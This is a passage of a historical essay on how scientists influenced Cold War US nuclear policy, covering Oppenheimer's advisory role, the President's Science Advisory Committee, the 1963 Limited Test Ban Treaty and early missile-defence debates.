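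No American or Soviet official ever raised the subject with the other side, so there is no refusal on record. York thought that if American restraint had delayed the superbomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, they might have managed to ban it, since both took arms limitation more seriously than Truman and Stalin had. He put the chance at much less than even but thought it had been worth a small risk.

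## The view that influence depended on access to the president

In 1949 Truman never considered Rabi's proposal for a pledge against the hydrogen bomb. Eight years later, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, Eisenhower turned to a committee that Rabi chaired. It recommended putting a science adviser in the White House, and Eisenhower did so within six weeks. In *Cardinal Choices*, Herken tells the history of nuclear advice as a series of such changes, with presidents accepting, resisting or ignoring scientists' advice.

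Herken took his title from the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow, who used it for choices that "determine whether we live or die". The review in Wilson Quarterly's *Current Books* quotes Herken's conclusion that who advises is "hardly less important" than who governs. It also quotes his conclusion that presidential science advising had "traveled full circle" by 1983, because Reagan, like Roosevelt, acted on the advice of a few people working in secret.

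Panofsky, who knew some of the episodes at first hand, drew a stronger lesson from the book in his Physics Today review (1993). He wrote that the success of scientific advice "ultimately rests on the 'chemistry'" between president and adviser, however the president organises it. He thought the book was weakest in its broad lessons because Herken had not asked which kinds of advice, and which advisers, had turned out well.

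*Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity?* (Borghi, 2019) compares Oppenheimer's work on international control, the Super and tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller bombs meant for use against armies. Oppenheimer was famous and persuasive throughout, but his results varied widely.

### International control

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and Truman asked a committee led by Acheson, the under secretary of state, to draft an American proposal. Acheson appointed a board of five consultants, chaired by Lilienthal. Oppenheimer was its only physicist, and by mid-March he had won over the others, who included a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto. Acheson remembered him as the most stimulating and creative mind in the group, and Groves recalled that "everybody genuflected" to him.

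Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. Besides inspecting national programmes, it would control all the dangerous work itself, including uranium mining, manufacturing and research, and governments would give up part of their sovereignty over that work. Any uranium mine that a government ran by itself would then be a sign of cheating.

Oppenheimer clearly influenced the report, but he did not control what happened to it. Byrnes, by now secretary of state, persuaded Truman to appoint Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. Baruch reduced the authority's powers and let the United States keep a stockpile of bombs. He also insisted on punishment for violators, regular inspections, and a Soviet promise not to veto the authority's actions. Oppenheimer predicted to Lilienthal that the Soviet Union would refuse and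 that Americans would take the refusal as proof of its warlike intentions.

Borghi thinks that Baruch's changes doomed the negotiations. He also reports Herken's finding that Baruch and Byrnes both sat on the board of a mining company with uranium interests, which the original plan would have threatened. This gave them a motive but does not prove that they acted on it. The Soviets might have rejected the original plan anyway. Oppenheimer later said that such close cooperation would contradict the Soviet belief that conflict with the capitalist world was inevitable. But Oppenheimer lost the argument over what the United States would offer, which Baruch's appointment decided. Truman, who came to call Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist", was never likely to overrule Byrnes for him.

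### The May-Johnson bill and the McMahon Act

The fight over domestic control went differently. On August 30, 1945, scientists at Los Alamos formed an association and soon wrote a statement on the danger of an arms race. Only three of 300 refused to sign. Oppenheimer sent the statement to the War Department, which classified it within the month with his consent. He thought speed mattered most for achieving international control, and he supported the May-Johnson bill for the same reason. The bill would have given power over atomic policy to a nine-member commission on which military officers could sit, and set severe penalties for security breaches.

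Many members of the association lobbied against the bill, and it failed. In August 1946 Truman instead signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after the senator who proposed it. The new Atomic Energy Commission was entirely civilian, but the law's secrecy rules were so harsh that many scientists who had fought the first bill became dissatisfied with the new law.

This episode is hard to explain by access. Oppenheimer had access to the War Department and backed the bill that lost, while colleagues who had to lobby from outside got the civilian commission they wanted. They had less success on secrecy, probably because civilian control only shifted power among Americans, while looser secrecy might have helped a foreign country build a bomb. Congress had other reasons to prefer civilians, so the scientists were not solely responsible for the result, but they had influenced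 it without an ally in the White House.

### The Super and the battlefield bomb

Borghi thinks Oppenheimer was fundamental in keeping Los Alamos working on fission bombs in the late 1940s. Teller and other supporters of the Super accused him of delaying it, but Borghi treats that claim as unsettled. The evidence for a deliberate delay is weak. Bernstein, whom Borghi cites, found that before the Soviet test the Super was short of scientists, materials and money. The General Advisory Committee's opposition in October 1949 delayed Truman's decision by only three months.

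Oppenheimer had meanwhile begun promoting smaller atomic bombs for use on the battlefield. In May 1946 he had told Truman that atomic bombs were overwhelmingly effective against cities, and argued on that basis against testing them on ships. He changed his mind when he learned of the Air Force's plans. Its war plan of 1948 called for dropping 50 atomic bombs, the whole American stockpile, on 20 Soviet cities. By 1950 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers, wanted to hit 70 cities with 133 bombs in one attack. Oppenheimer later called the plans of 1951 "the goddamnest thing I ever saw". He argued that with smaller bombs and modest ground forces, "battle could be brought back to the battlefield", and the cities of both sides might survive.

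Oppenheimer promoted battlefield weapons through committees, starting with a panel he chaired that reported in favour of them in August 1948. He advised both the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department, so he could tell officers what the laboratories might build for them. Walter Whitman, a colleague on the commission's General Advisory Committee, testified in 1954 that Oppenheimer had done "more than any other man" to teach the military about uses of the bomb other than strategic bombing. In October 1949 Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal told Truman that tactical weapons were practical and affordable. In December 1950 three generals and an admiral joined Oppenheimer in a unanimous report that gave priority to work on fission bombs.

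A year later Oppenheimer went to Paris to see Eisenhower, then the commander of NATO forces in Europe, on behalf of Project Vista, a study of how to defend Western Europe. He had drafted its central chapter. Vista recommended setting aside a third of the American stockpile for tactical use in Europe. According to Borghi, the study convinced Eisenhower, but the Air Force, which stood to lose those bombs, suppressed the report until the early 1980s.

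Borghi calls Oppenheimer's influence on tactical weapons decisive, which may be too strong. General James Gavin had been looking for ways to use nuclear weapons in ground warfare since 1946, the Korean War brought the money to build them, and Truman had approved a large expansion before Vista reported. The Army would probably have got its bombs eventually. The case that Oppenheimer affected the timing is stronger. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, on whom Borghi relies, points out that scientists had a monopoly on information about nuclear weapons in the early years. This meant that few officers could ask for a small bomb before a physicist had told them it was possible.

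### What separated success from failure

Oppenheimer's relationship with Truman was poor throughout, so it cannot explain why he prevailed on some issues and lost on others. The support he had from other officials explains more. Tactical weapons offered the Army and Navy a share of a nuclear mission that the Air Force had dominated, so generals and admirals had their own reasons to repeat his arguments. Acheson and Lilienthal supported him on international control, but Byrnes and Baruch had the final say. Lilienthal and Kennan supported him on the Super, but the Defense Department and most of the congressional committee opposed him.

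A scientist's influence also depended on whether officials felt they needed his advice. An officer who wanted to know whether a bomb could be made small enough for the battlefield had to ask someone like Oppenheimer, but Byrnes and Acheson did not think they needed a physicist to predict what Stalin would do.

Tactical weapons were also the only cause in which he was asking the government to build something, which fits the view that scientists had most influence when they argued for weapons. Three cases are too few to choose between these explanations, because the campaign for tactical weapons combined military allies, a technical monopoly and a request for more bombs. Borghi's comparison is still evidence against the idea that a famous adviser who is influential on one subject will be influential on others.

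### The 1954 hearing

Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953. *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* (Pielke and Klein, 2009) describes how he kept scientists who disagreed with him away from Eisenhower, although he had no scientific training. He had a grudge against Oppenheimer, who had humiliated him before Congress in 1949.

Strauss could exclude Oppenheimer because the secrecy rules that Congress had written into the McMahon Act barred anyone without a clearance from advising the commission. The commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, wrote to Oppenheimer that it had suspended his clearance. One of the charges was that his opposition to the hydrogen bomb had "definitely slowed down its development". At the hearing in April and May 1954, Oppenheimer answered that he had stopped opposing the bomb once Teller and Ulam had found a workable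 design, explaining that people go ahead with an idea once they see that it is "technically sweet".

A board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, and on June 29 the commissioners agreed, with only Smyth dissenting. *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, Herken's research notes for his later book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, shows how one-sided the process was. At Strauss's request the FBI had tapped Oppenheimer's telephone. When the board's chairman thought the draft of the dissenting opinion too weak, he had Roger Robb, the lawyer who had argued the case against Oppenheimer, rewrite it. Strauss kept the hydrogen bomb out of the commission's public statement to avoid alienating other scientists. Teller, who had testified against Oppenheimer, wrote to Strauss in July that he had made "a grave mistake" by implying that a man's opinions could make him a security risk.

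Oppenheimer left the GAC in 1952 and was losing influence before he lost his clearance. The hearing did more damage to the advice the government still received from scientists. Bush wrote that it had "gravely damaged" relations between the government and scientists. That July a visitor overheard Oppenheimer tell a caller that the worst of it was that "now the president gets the wrong advice on the atom".

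According to Garwin (2012), in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, Eisenhower wanted a world moratorium on nuclear tests in 1954 but could not persuade his own administration. Strauss was among those who argued against it. The need for access was mutual, as Eisenhower also needed to hear from other scientists.

### The President's Science Advisory Committee

During the Korean War, Truman approved a science advisory committee on the advice of the banker William Golden and placed it in the Office of Defense Mobilization. He paid it so little attention that some members thought it a "good-for-nothing committee". Two leading scientific administrators, DuBridge and James Killian, had told Golden in 1950 that they were content to wait, because a stronger organisation would form around scientists when a crisis came.

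Eisenhower met the committee on March 27, 1954, and asked what science could do for national security. This led to a panel of 42 people under Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In its 1955 report, the panel urged the government to speed up work on intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. A group under Edwin Land, the inventor of instant photography, originated the U-2 spy plane and the first photographic satellites. Garwin later served on Land's panel, so he is not a neutral judge of its work, but the aircraft and satellites were built.

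Eisenhower saw more scientists in the two weeks after Sputnik than in the year before. He moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), made Killian his science adviser, and promised him information from across the government. Killian was trained in management, not science, and had a talent for organising experts and explaining what they found.

PSAC's 18 members met for two days a month, and it had about a dozen panels at any time. Scientists often remember its first years as a golden age, but Pielke and Klein think the president's science adviser was highly influential only briefly after Sputnik. When Eisenhower left office, he warned that policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

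Under Johnson, a place in the White House gave scientists less influence than before. Donald Hornig, his science adviser, could not recall the president ever asking him to settle a scientific question. In 1969 Garwin described a talk by Chester Cooper, who had handled Vietnam on McGeorge Bundy's staff. Cooper had not known then that PSAC existed, although three of its panels were working intensively on the war in the same building.

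### How the committee ended

PSAC's relations with Richard Nixon broke down partly over missile defence. Each year the Army had a new system ready to deploy, and PSAC's Strategic Military Panel sent the president a top-secret assessment of it. The assessment explained how well the system would work and how an enemy could defeat it with countermeasures, overwhelm it with many warheads or destroy it with a few. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote on a memo from an aide, "We must get PSAC out of strategy."

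Some members also wanted to testify to Congress on missile defence as private citizens. They first asked DuBridge, by then Nixon's science adviser, whether they should resign. DuBridge asked Nixon, then told them to stay because Congress should hear their views. Others in the White House were less pleased, and they also disliked Garwin's testimony against the supersonic transport, a passenger aircraft that Nixon supported.

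The Wilson Quarterly reviewer cites the aircraft as a case of successful advice, saying that Garwin helped convince Nixon in 1969 that it was too costly. This is hard to reconcile with the anger at Garwin's testimony, and it conflicts with the account that Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel wrote in the early 1970s. Their chapter *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* and the one after it describe how Nixon did not follow the advice he had, and how his administration suppressed its own unfavourable reviews of the project and gave the press more reassuring reports.

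Nixon abolished PSAC in early 1973. Garwin thinks the conflict over missile defence probably contributed, while the Wilson Quarterly reviewer blames scientists' criticism of the Vietnam War. Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* gives a more immediate cause. Edward David, DuBridge's successor, resigned because Nixon would not listen to him, and Nixon responded by dissolving both the committee and David's post. These accounts are compatible, and David's recollections suggest that Nixon's hostility went well beyond any one report. Nixon once ordered him to cut off all federal money to MIT because he disliked the politics of its president, Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser. Another aide told David to do nothing, and the order lapsed.

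Pielke and Klein add a more gradual cause, the growth of scientific advice across the government. About 350 scientists advised the federal government in 1950, many of them friends from wartime projects. By 2003 there were about 8,000, on some 400 committees. As the departments acquired their own experts, presidents had less need for a few eminent generalists. This helps to explain why PSAC never returned in its old form, though not why it ended in 1973. Gerald Ford restored the adviser's post, and in 1976 Congress made the adviser the director of a new White House office. As a side effect, the law allowed Congress to call the adviser to testify, which gave later presidents a reason to keep advisers out of their inner circle.

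### Reagan's missile defence plan

Reagan had no science adviser for his first three months in office in 1981. According to the Kirkus review of Herken's book, no serious candidate would take the job. Reagan considered abolishing the post, and his budget director wanted to gut the adviser's staff because "they'll only give us contrary advice". The physicist George Keyworth took the job and later described himself as "a single-issue Science Advisor", the issue being missile defence.

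On March 23, 1983, Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to intercept Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. Accounts differ on who had advised him. The physicists John Bardeen and Hans Bethe, in a 1986 article described in Physics Today (1988), complained that he had launched the programme without consulting his own science adviser, Keyworth, or the White House Science Council. An admirer of the speech had heard that Keyworth made "a major contribution" to the thinking behind it, according to a paper that the Reagan Library (2025) has put online. The admirer was repeating a rumour, while Bardeen and Bethe opposed the plan and were not present at the discussions. According to the Wilson Quarterly, Herken believes that Keyworth failed to tell Reagan the system would be almost impossible to build, and that Reagan wanted to hear no objections. If Herken is right,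 it hardly mattered whether Reagan had consulted Keyworth.

The larger dispute is over Teller's role. Those who consider it central argue that the plan was attractive only if it could be built, and that Reagan needed a world-famous physicist to say that it could. Zuckerman thought that Livermore's nuclear-powered lasers had prompted Teller to approach Reagan.

But Teller was not the only source of the idea. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, American and Soviet scientists kept working on lasers and particle beams after the 1972 treaty, and most of them needed little urging because their jobs depended on it. According to another paper at the Reagan Library, a Pentagon research agency judged in the early 1980s that 24 chemical lasers in low orbit could significantly blunt a Soviet attack. These were a different technology from Teller's. The Pentagon showed little enthusiasm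 because it was trying to win support for a new offensive missile, the MX. So Reagan could have found some technical basis for his hopes without Teller, and he was not giving in to pressure from the military.

Reagan also announced a goal and left the design to others, so no particular invention had to be ready. Panofsky saw the plan as one of several cases in which presidents believed that science could "perform on command". Teller probably made Reagan more confident, but the evidence that Teller changed the decision is weaker than the evidence that Oppenheimer brought tactical weapons forward. The Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985) reported that more than 700 scientists, 54 of them Nobel laureates, had called for an end to the programme. Garwin, who could have written to the president fifteen years earlier, spoke at their news conference.

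### How welcome advice differs from ratification

Even if presidents take advice only when they want it, Herken's view differs from the ratification argument when a president wants something but cannot get it without help. In 1954, for example, Eisenhower wanted to stop nuclear tests, but experts from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission told him it was too dangerous. Primack and von Hippel write that PSAC, which shared his and Kennedy's interest in a test ban, later helped both presidents stand up to such "prophecies of doom". Such advice can change what a president does even when he already agrees with it, because without it he might give way. Roosevelt was in a similar position in 1941, when he was willing to pay for a bomb but had no one he trusted to tell him it would work.

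It is hard to tell such cases from the others. According to Primack and von Hippel, presidents tended to choose science advisers who shared their politics, so the advice would often have matched policy even if it had no effect. They cite Anne Cahn's study of scientists who advised on missile defence. With very few exceptions, presidential advisers who supported deployment also advised the Defense Department, and Defense Department advisers who opposed it also advised the president. Panofsky, however, recalled that under Eisenhower and Kennedy nobody asked about committee members' political persuasions. Both accounts may be right, because a president could ignore advisers' party loyalties and still know their views on a test ban.

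The argument can also become circular. If the only sign that advice suited a president is that he took it, no case could count against the view. Historians need to know what the president wanted before he heard the advice. The spy plane is a good case of influence by this test, because Eisenhower had asked an open question and got an answer he had not planned on.

PSAC had some influence even on Nixon, the president most hostile to it. In 1969 he renounced biological weapons, after a review in which, Garwin says, PSAC's technical points played only a small part. The committee's panel then asked him whether this covered toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon had apparently not decided, and the question led him to extend the ban to include them.

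Even advisers whom a president trusted seldom chose which issues they advised on. Primack and von Hippel found that the advisory system rarely raised significant new issues and mostly responded to those raised by others. The report they considered PSAC's best began in 1962, when Garwin handed his colleagues Rachel Carson's magazine articles on pesticides. Kennedy was already worried, and the public soon was too. The committee's access to him became useful because a writer outside the government had warned about pesticides.

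## The view that scientists brought about the 1963 test ban

From 1954, scientists outside the government warned the public about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. Beginning in late 1957, members of PSAC, the White House science advisory committee, told Eisenhower and later Kennedy that the country could safely agree to stop testing. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

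Von Hippel counts the treaty among scientists' successes and focuses mainly on the public campaign. Greene (2006), in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, looks instead at the secret debate within Eisenhower's administration.

### The fallout campaign

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Winds carried the fallout over Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, and over a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died. According to von Hippel, the American government kept the islanders' exposure quiet but could not conceal the crew's, because the boat had returned to Japan. Strauss blamed an unexpected shift in the wind. Japan and India called for an immediate halt to testing.

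Scientists then showed that fallout also endangered people far from the tests. About half the radioactivity from the largest explosions rose into the stratosphere and came down slowly all over the world. Part of it was strontium-90, which has a half-life of 30 years and which the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. A community group in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth for a survey, which found easily measurable amounts of strontium-90 in them. Linus Pauling and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov estimated that carbon-14 from the tests would eventually cause millions of cases of serious illness. Tests create carbon-14 from nitrogen in the air, and it has a half-life of 5,600 years.

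Nobody can see or feel such doses of radiation, so the public depended on scientists to report them. In Britain, the physicist Joseph Rotblat calculated that the American government had greatly understated the radioactivity its tests released. Ralph Lapp, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, wrote a best-selling book about the Lucky Dragon. Pauling's 1957 appeal gathered 2,000 American signatures within two weeks. It called for an end to all nuclear tests, according to the Arms Control Association.

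Some campaigners cared more about the arms race than about health. The physicist David Inglis argued in November 1954 that a test ban would slow the development of new weapons and keep other countries from building hydrogen bombs. But the public controversy was mostly about fallout, and a government could answer complaints about it by testing underground.

Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, felt "growing pressure" to move towards ending tests, according to a later internal State Department history cited in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011). The department's historians had little reason to exaggerate the protesters' importance.

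### Eisenhower's change of course

Snead (2008), reviewing Greene's book, says Greene thinks that Eisenhower was strongly committed to a test ban from 1954, but that Strauss's control over scientific advice held him back until 1957. In *Captive of a Scientific-Technological Elite*, Greene (2015) applies the title's phrase, taken from Eisenhower's farewell address, to the president's own advisers. He thinks Strauss, Teller and their allies monopolised the technical conclusions Eisenhower had to rely on, and led him to think that most scientists agreed with them.

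Other historians doubt that Eisenhower wanted a ban so strongly. Martha Smith-Norris, whose work Bridger summarises, thinks he took no firm stand on testing until his last year in office, because his defence policy depended on a very large nuclear stockpile. If she is right, PSAC persuaded a president who was not committed to a treaty to pause testing, rather than enabling him to do what he already wanted, as Greene argues.

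Sputnik gave the ban's supporters an opportunity, although Wang (2015) points out that it was not clear at first how the United States should respond to the satellite. In an earlier history of PSAC, which Bridger quotes, Wang stresses that the committee's members examined the purposes of government technology as well as the means. Eisenhower could now hear from eminent physicists who disagreed with Teller, and Bethe led a PSAC group on the test ban.

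In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed to Khrushchev that experts from both sides work out how to monitor a ban, and Khrushchev accepted a month later. On July 30 Teller and Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, offered their own plan for a limited moratorium. According to Bridger, Teller feared that Eisenhower would otherwise accept a complete ban. The United States held its last test on October 30, and negotiations opened in Geneva the next day.

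The order of events supports Greene. The protests had begun in 1954, but Eisenhower's policy changed only after his advisers did, and Teller's offer of a compromise suggests he thought he was losing. Still, public pressure was growing during the same months, so PSAC was probably not the only reason for the moratorium. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between rival powers, classifies the moratorium as a partial success that later failed. The two governments still needed a treaty, which required them to agree on how to detect cheating.

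### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Tests in the air can be detected by their debris. From a distance, the only sign of an underground explosion may be a tremor, and earthquakes produce thousands of similar tremors every year.

Seismologists can sometimes tell an explosion from an earthquake by the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward on every side, so every station should record a push first. In most earthquakes, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. A clear initial pull at any station therefore rules out an explosion. But the first movement is slight, and if the explosion is small or the station is far away, background vibration hides it. Someone then has to visit the site to settle the question.

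Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Barth (1998) describes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* how they considered detecting tests by sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris as well as seismic waves. They concluded that a network of control posts could provide "a workable and effective control system". For underground tests, however, they had to extrapolate from a single American explosion of 1.7 kilotons.

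That October the United States set off seven more explosions underground, and five of them produced useful signals. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were much harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When the two countries' scientists met again in November 1959, they could not agree on what the data meant.

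Seismologists express the size of a tremor as a magnitude, M, and each whole step on the scale represents a wave ten times larger. The delegations proposed different formulas for the magnitude that an explosion of Y kilotons would produce:

- The American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y.
- The Soviet formula was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

For a one-kiloton explosion log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. The two formulas give the same answer at about 45 kilotons, so the quarrel was mainly about small tests. Half a magnitude mattered for those tests because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000, and the Soviets eventually reduced theirs to 3,000.

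The Soviet scientists reached their formula by leaving out the smaller explosions and recalculating some of the magnitudes. They also rejected every reading from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away as unreliable. The Americans used all the data and accused them of bad statistics. The Soviets replied that the American seismographs did not meet the specifications agreed in 1958.

The other setback to agreement was a method of hiding a test. At Teller's suggestion, scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that exploding a bomb in a very large underground cavity could make the seismic signal up to 300 times smaller. The hot gas would spread out before it reached the walls, so it would shake the rock less. A bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima might then go undetected by the network. Soviet experts answered that a cavity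 would make essentially no difference, or might even strengthen the signal.

Barth found that every scientist at the 1959 talks took his own country's side, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about the test ban. He found no instructions telling the Americans to stress disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. Bethe wanted a test ban, but he defended the cavity theory alongside Albert Latter of RAND, who did not want one. This also makes it hard to dismiss the American doubts as a trick by the ban's opponents.

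### Why underground tests stayed legal

The technical problems had already led the United States to suggest a more limited treaty. According to the United Nations, the American proposal of April 1959 would have banned tests in the atmosphere up to an altitude of 50 kilometres, with simplified monitoring and no on-site inspection. The Soviet Union rejected it as inadequate. Talks on a complete ban continued until May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations between the two governments broke down.

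In March 1961 a panel under James Fisk, who had led the American experts at Geneva, told President Kennedy that there was "no known way" to identify an underground explosion by its seismic signals alone. But the panel thought that American forces could deter an attack even if the Soviet Union cheated. A week later a RAND group, which accepted the same seismology, recommended leaving small underground tests out of any ban. The two groups disagreed about how much a few secret tests would matter, which they could not determine from seismology.

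In the summer of 1962, new evidence lent support to the Soviet position. Bridger reports that American researchers had greatly overestimated how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. The corrected figure largely agreed with the one Soviet scientists had given in 1958. Better instruments also meant the network needed fewer stations.

If the technical doubts had been the main obstacle, a complete ban should now have been within reach. British and American experts still unanimously wanted a right to inspect, but they needed fewer visits than before. The Atomic Energy Commission's chief concern, according to its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was what an end to underground testing would do to "the vitality of our laboratories". Ten years later, York, Kistiakowsky and other former officials wrote in a statement for the Federation of American Scientists that much of the opposition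 to a complete ban came from the desire to go on testing, not from fear of Soviet cheating.

By early 1963 the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was prepared to offer six. The two sides did not close even this small gap. In June Khrushchev called inspection a form of espionage. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, hinted that the Chiefs might testify in the Senate against a complete ban, but said they might be able to support a ban on atmospheric tests only.

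A partial ban avoided all these difficulties. It needed no inspectors, it let the laboratories keep working, and it would end the fallout from American, Soviet and British tests. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 34 senators proposed such a treaty at the end of May. Talks opened in Moscow on July 15, and the three countries' foreign ministers signed on August 5.

### How the government contained its critics

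Unlike von Hippel, who sees a success, the historian Paul Rubinson concludes in his dissertation, *Containing science*, that the Cold War struggle between antinuclear scientists and the American government ended in "the consistent defeat of scientists' dissent". His book *Redefining Science* (2016) describes how the government treated science as a strictly technical activity and dismissed moral objections to nuclear weapons as "emotional".

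Several episodes fit this account. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and asked whether Communists had helped his campaign. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, Edward R. Murrow, the head of the US Information Agency, advised Kennedy to play on the world's fear of fallout. Murrow hoped this would also damage the British movement against the bomb. By 1963 the government was using the scientists' arguments while keeping many of the people who had made them out of public view. An aide planning the campaign for the treaty that year wanted to "contain" SANE, the largest American antinuclear group, and to put forward Nobel laureates instead.

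Rubinson also blames the advisers. In an article that Bridger discusses, he argues that the Oppenheimer hearing had scared them into using only technical arguments, which made a complete ban depend on a detection problem they could not solve. Bridger disagrees, because she finds that few scientists apart from Teller campaigned against the ban, and that York and Wiesner often argued on moral and political grounds. In February 1962, for example, Wiesner proposed that both countries end all nuclear weapons research and admit permanent inspectors to their laboratories.

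Her best reply is that Pauling's moral case was strong against tests that exposed other people's children to fallout, but gave little reason to stop underground tests. Bolder moral language from PSAC would therefore probably not have won a complete ban.

Yet Bridger's own evidence includes two occasions when Kennedy went against his science advisers. In July 1961 a PSAC panel under Panofsky reported that the United States had no urgent need to resume testing. Kennedy decided in August to resume anyway, though the Soviet Union announced its own tests before he could announce his decision. That winter Wiesner argued against new tests in the atmosphere, while nearly all the president's other senior advisers favoured them. Kennedy announced in March 1962 that the tests would go ahead. McGeorge Bundy did give Wiesner some credit for keeping a complete ban under consideration. He told Kennedy in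 July that he and Wiesner had "fully preserved your freedom of choice".

Sakharov had even less success in Moscow. In 1961 he told Khrushchev that most of the planned Soviet tests were unnecessary. As Sakharov remembered it, Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

### Cuba, Khrushchev and the Senate

Khrushchev changed his mind between 1961 and 1963, but probably not because of a scientist. Barth thinks the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led the American and Soviet governments to make a serious effort at arms control. The historian Vojtech Mastny, whom Bridger finds convincing, thinks that both governments had higher priorities from 1958 to 1962, and that no test ban could succeed until they had settled most of them. The Kennedy administration offered Khrushchev a complete ban and a partial one, and he would accept only the partial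 one.

In Washington, scientists helped the treaty through the Senate. PSAC stated publicly in August 1963 that existing methods could detect violations, and Killian, Kistiakowsky, Rabi and York planned private meetings with important senators. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed, so the scientists' lobbying is unlikely to have decided the vote. Opposition from the Joint Chiefs would have been a greater danger to the treaty, but the exemption for underground tests had made it easier for them to support it.

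### Testing before and after the treaty

The treaty moved tests underground but did not make them less frequent. The United States carried out roughly 350 tests from 1945 to the end of 1963 and nearly 700 more from 1964 until it stopped in 1992, a higher yearly average. Hugh DeWitt, who criticized testing from inside the weapons laboratories, wrote in 1983 that there was still almost one explosion a week worldwide.

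The National Security Archive calls the treaty a significant public health success, but adds that it helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. France and China did not sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The campaigners who had worried about fallout got most of what they wanted, but Inglis and the others who had hoped to slow the arms race got very little.

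### How much credit scientists deserve

There is a good case that scientists put a test ban on the agenda. Disarmament talks had been stuck since 1946, and by 1957 the American and Soviet governments were looking for a small first step. The campaign against fallout gave them a strong reason to make a test ban that step. The Nuclear Museum's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes the signatories' aim of ending "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances".

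The Lucky Dragon incident would have caused an outcry even without Pauling. But nobody would have known that fallout was reaching children in Missouri if scientists had not measured it. Without that knowledge, Kennedy and Khrushchev would have had much less to gain from a treaty that let their laboratories go on testing, and they might not have signed one. This claim is about scientists as a group, because several people were doing similar work and no single person was essential.

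Scientists also helped bring about the exemption for underground tests, though mostly not the scientists who campaigned for the ban. Teller, Latter and the seismologists who raised the estimated number of earthquakes gave officials a respectable reason to resist a complete ban. But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Chiefs kept resisting after the estimate came down, so they would probably have fought for underground testing anyway.

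The timing strongly supports crediting PSAC with the 1958 moratorium, but only weakly supports crediting it with the 1963 treaty. Khrushchev rejected a similar ban when Eisenhower offered it in April 1959, then accepted one four years later, although the scientific case for banning atmospheric tests had hardly changed.

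## The view that scientists on both sides limited missile defences and testing

The Limited Test Ban Treaty left both superpowers free to test underground and to build defences against each other's missiles. They limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 and stopped testing in the early 1990s. Two political scientists argue that scientists on both sides helped bring about such limits by making the same arguments to both governments, which is the most ambitious claim made for scientists' influence.

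Leaders in Washington and Moscow had to plan for a kind of war that nobody had experienced. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that they therefore depended on theories and models developed by an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who share knowledge and beliefs about cause and effect. In Adler's view, this community played a key part in making arms control an idea that other countries understood and practised.

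Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) looks at how such ideas reached Moscow. Using Russian archives and interviews, he concludes that scientists and activists who worked across borders were at times crucial to Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. He thinks they encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones. In a review of the book, Abrams (2001) dismisses as "conservative mythology" the rival view that Reagan's military spending forced the Soviet Union to give way.

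If Adler and Evangelista are right, an American scientist whose president ignored him could still affect policy by persuading a colleague who advised Soviet leaders.

### Why physicists opposed missile defence

A long-range missile sends its warheads into space, where they coast for most of their flight. Space has no air to slow light objects more than heavy ones, so a balloon travels as fast as a warhead. An attacker can release many cheap decoys with each warhead, and the defender must either tell them apart or shoot at everything. Garwin and Bethe's March 1968 article explained decoys and other ways to confuse or blind the radars that guided the interceptors. According to von Hippel's summary, any country that could build intercontinental missiles could also build these countermeasures.

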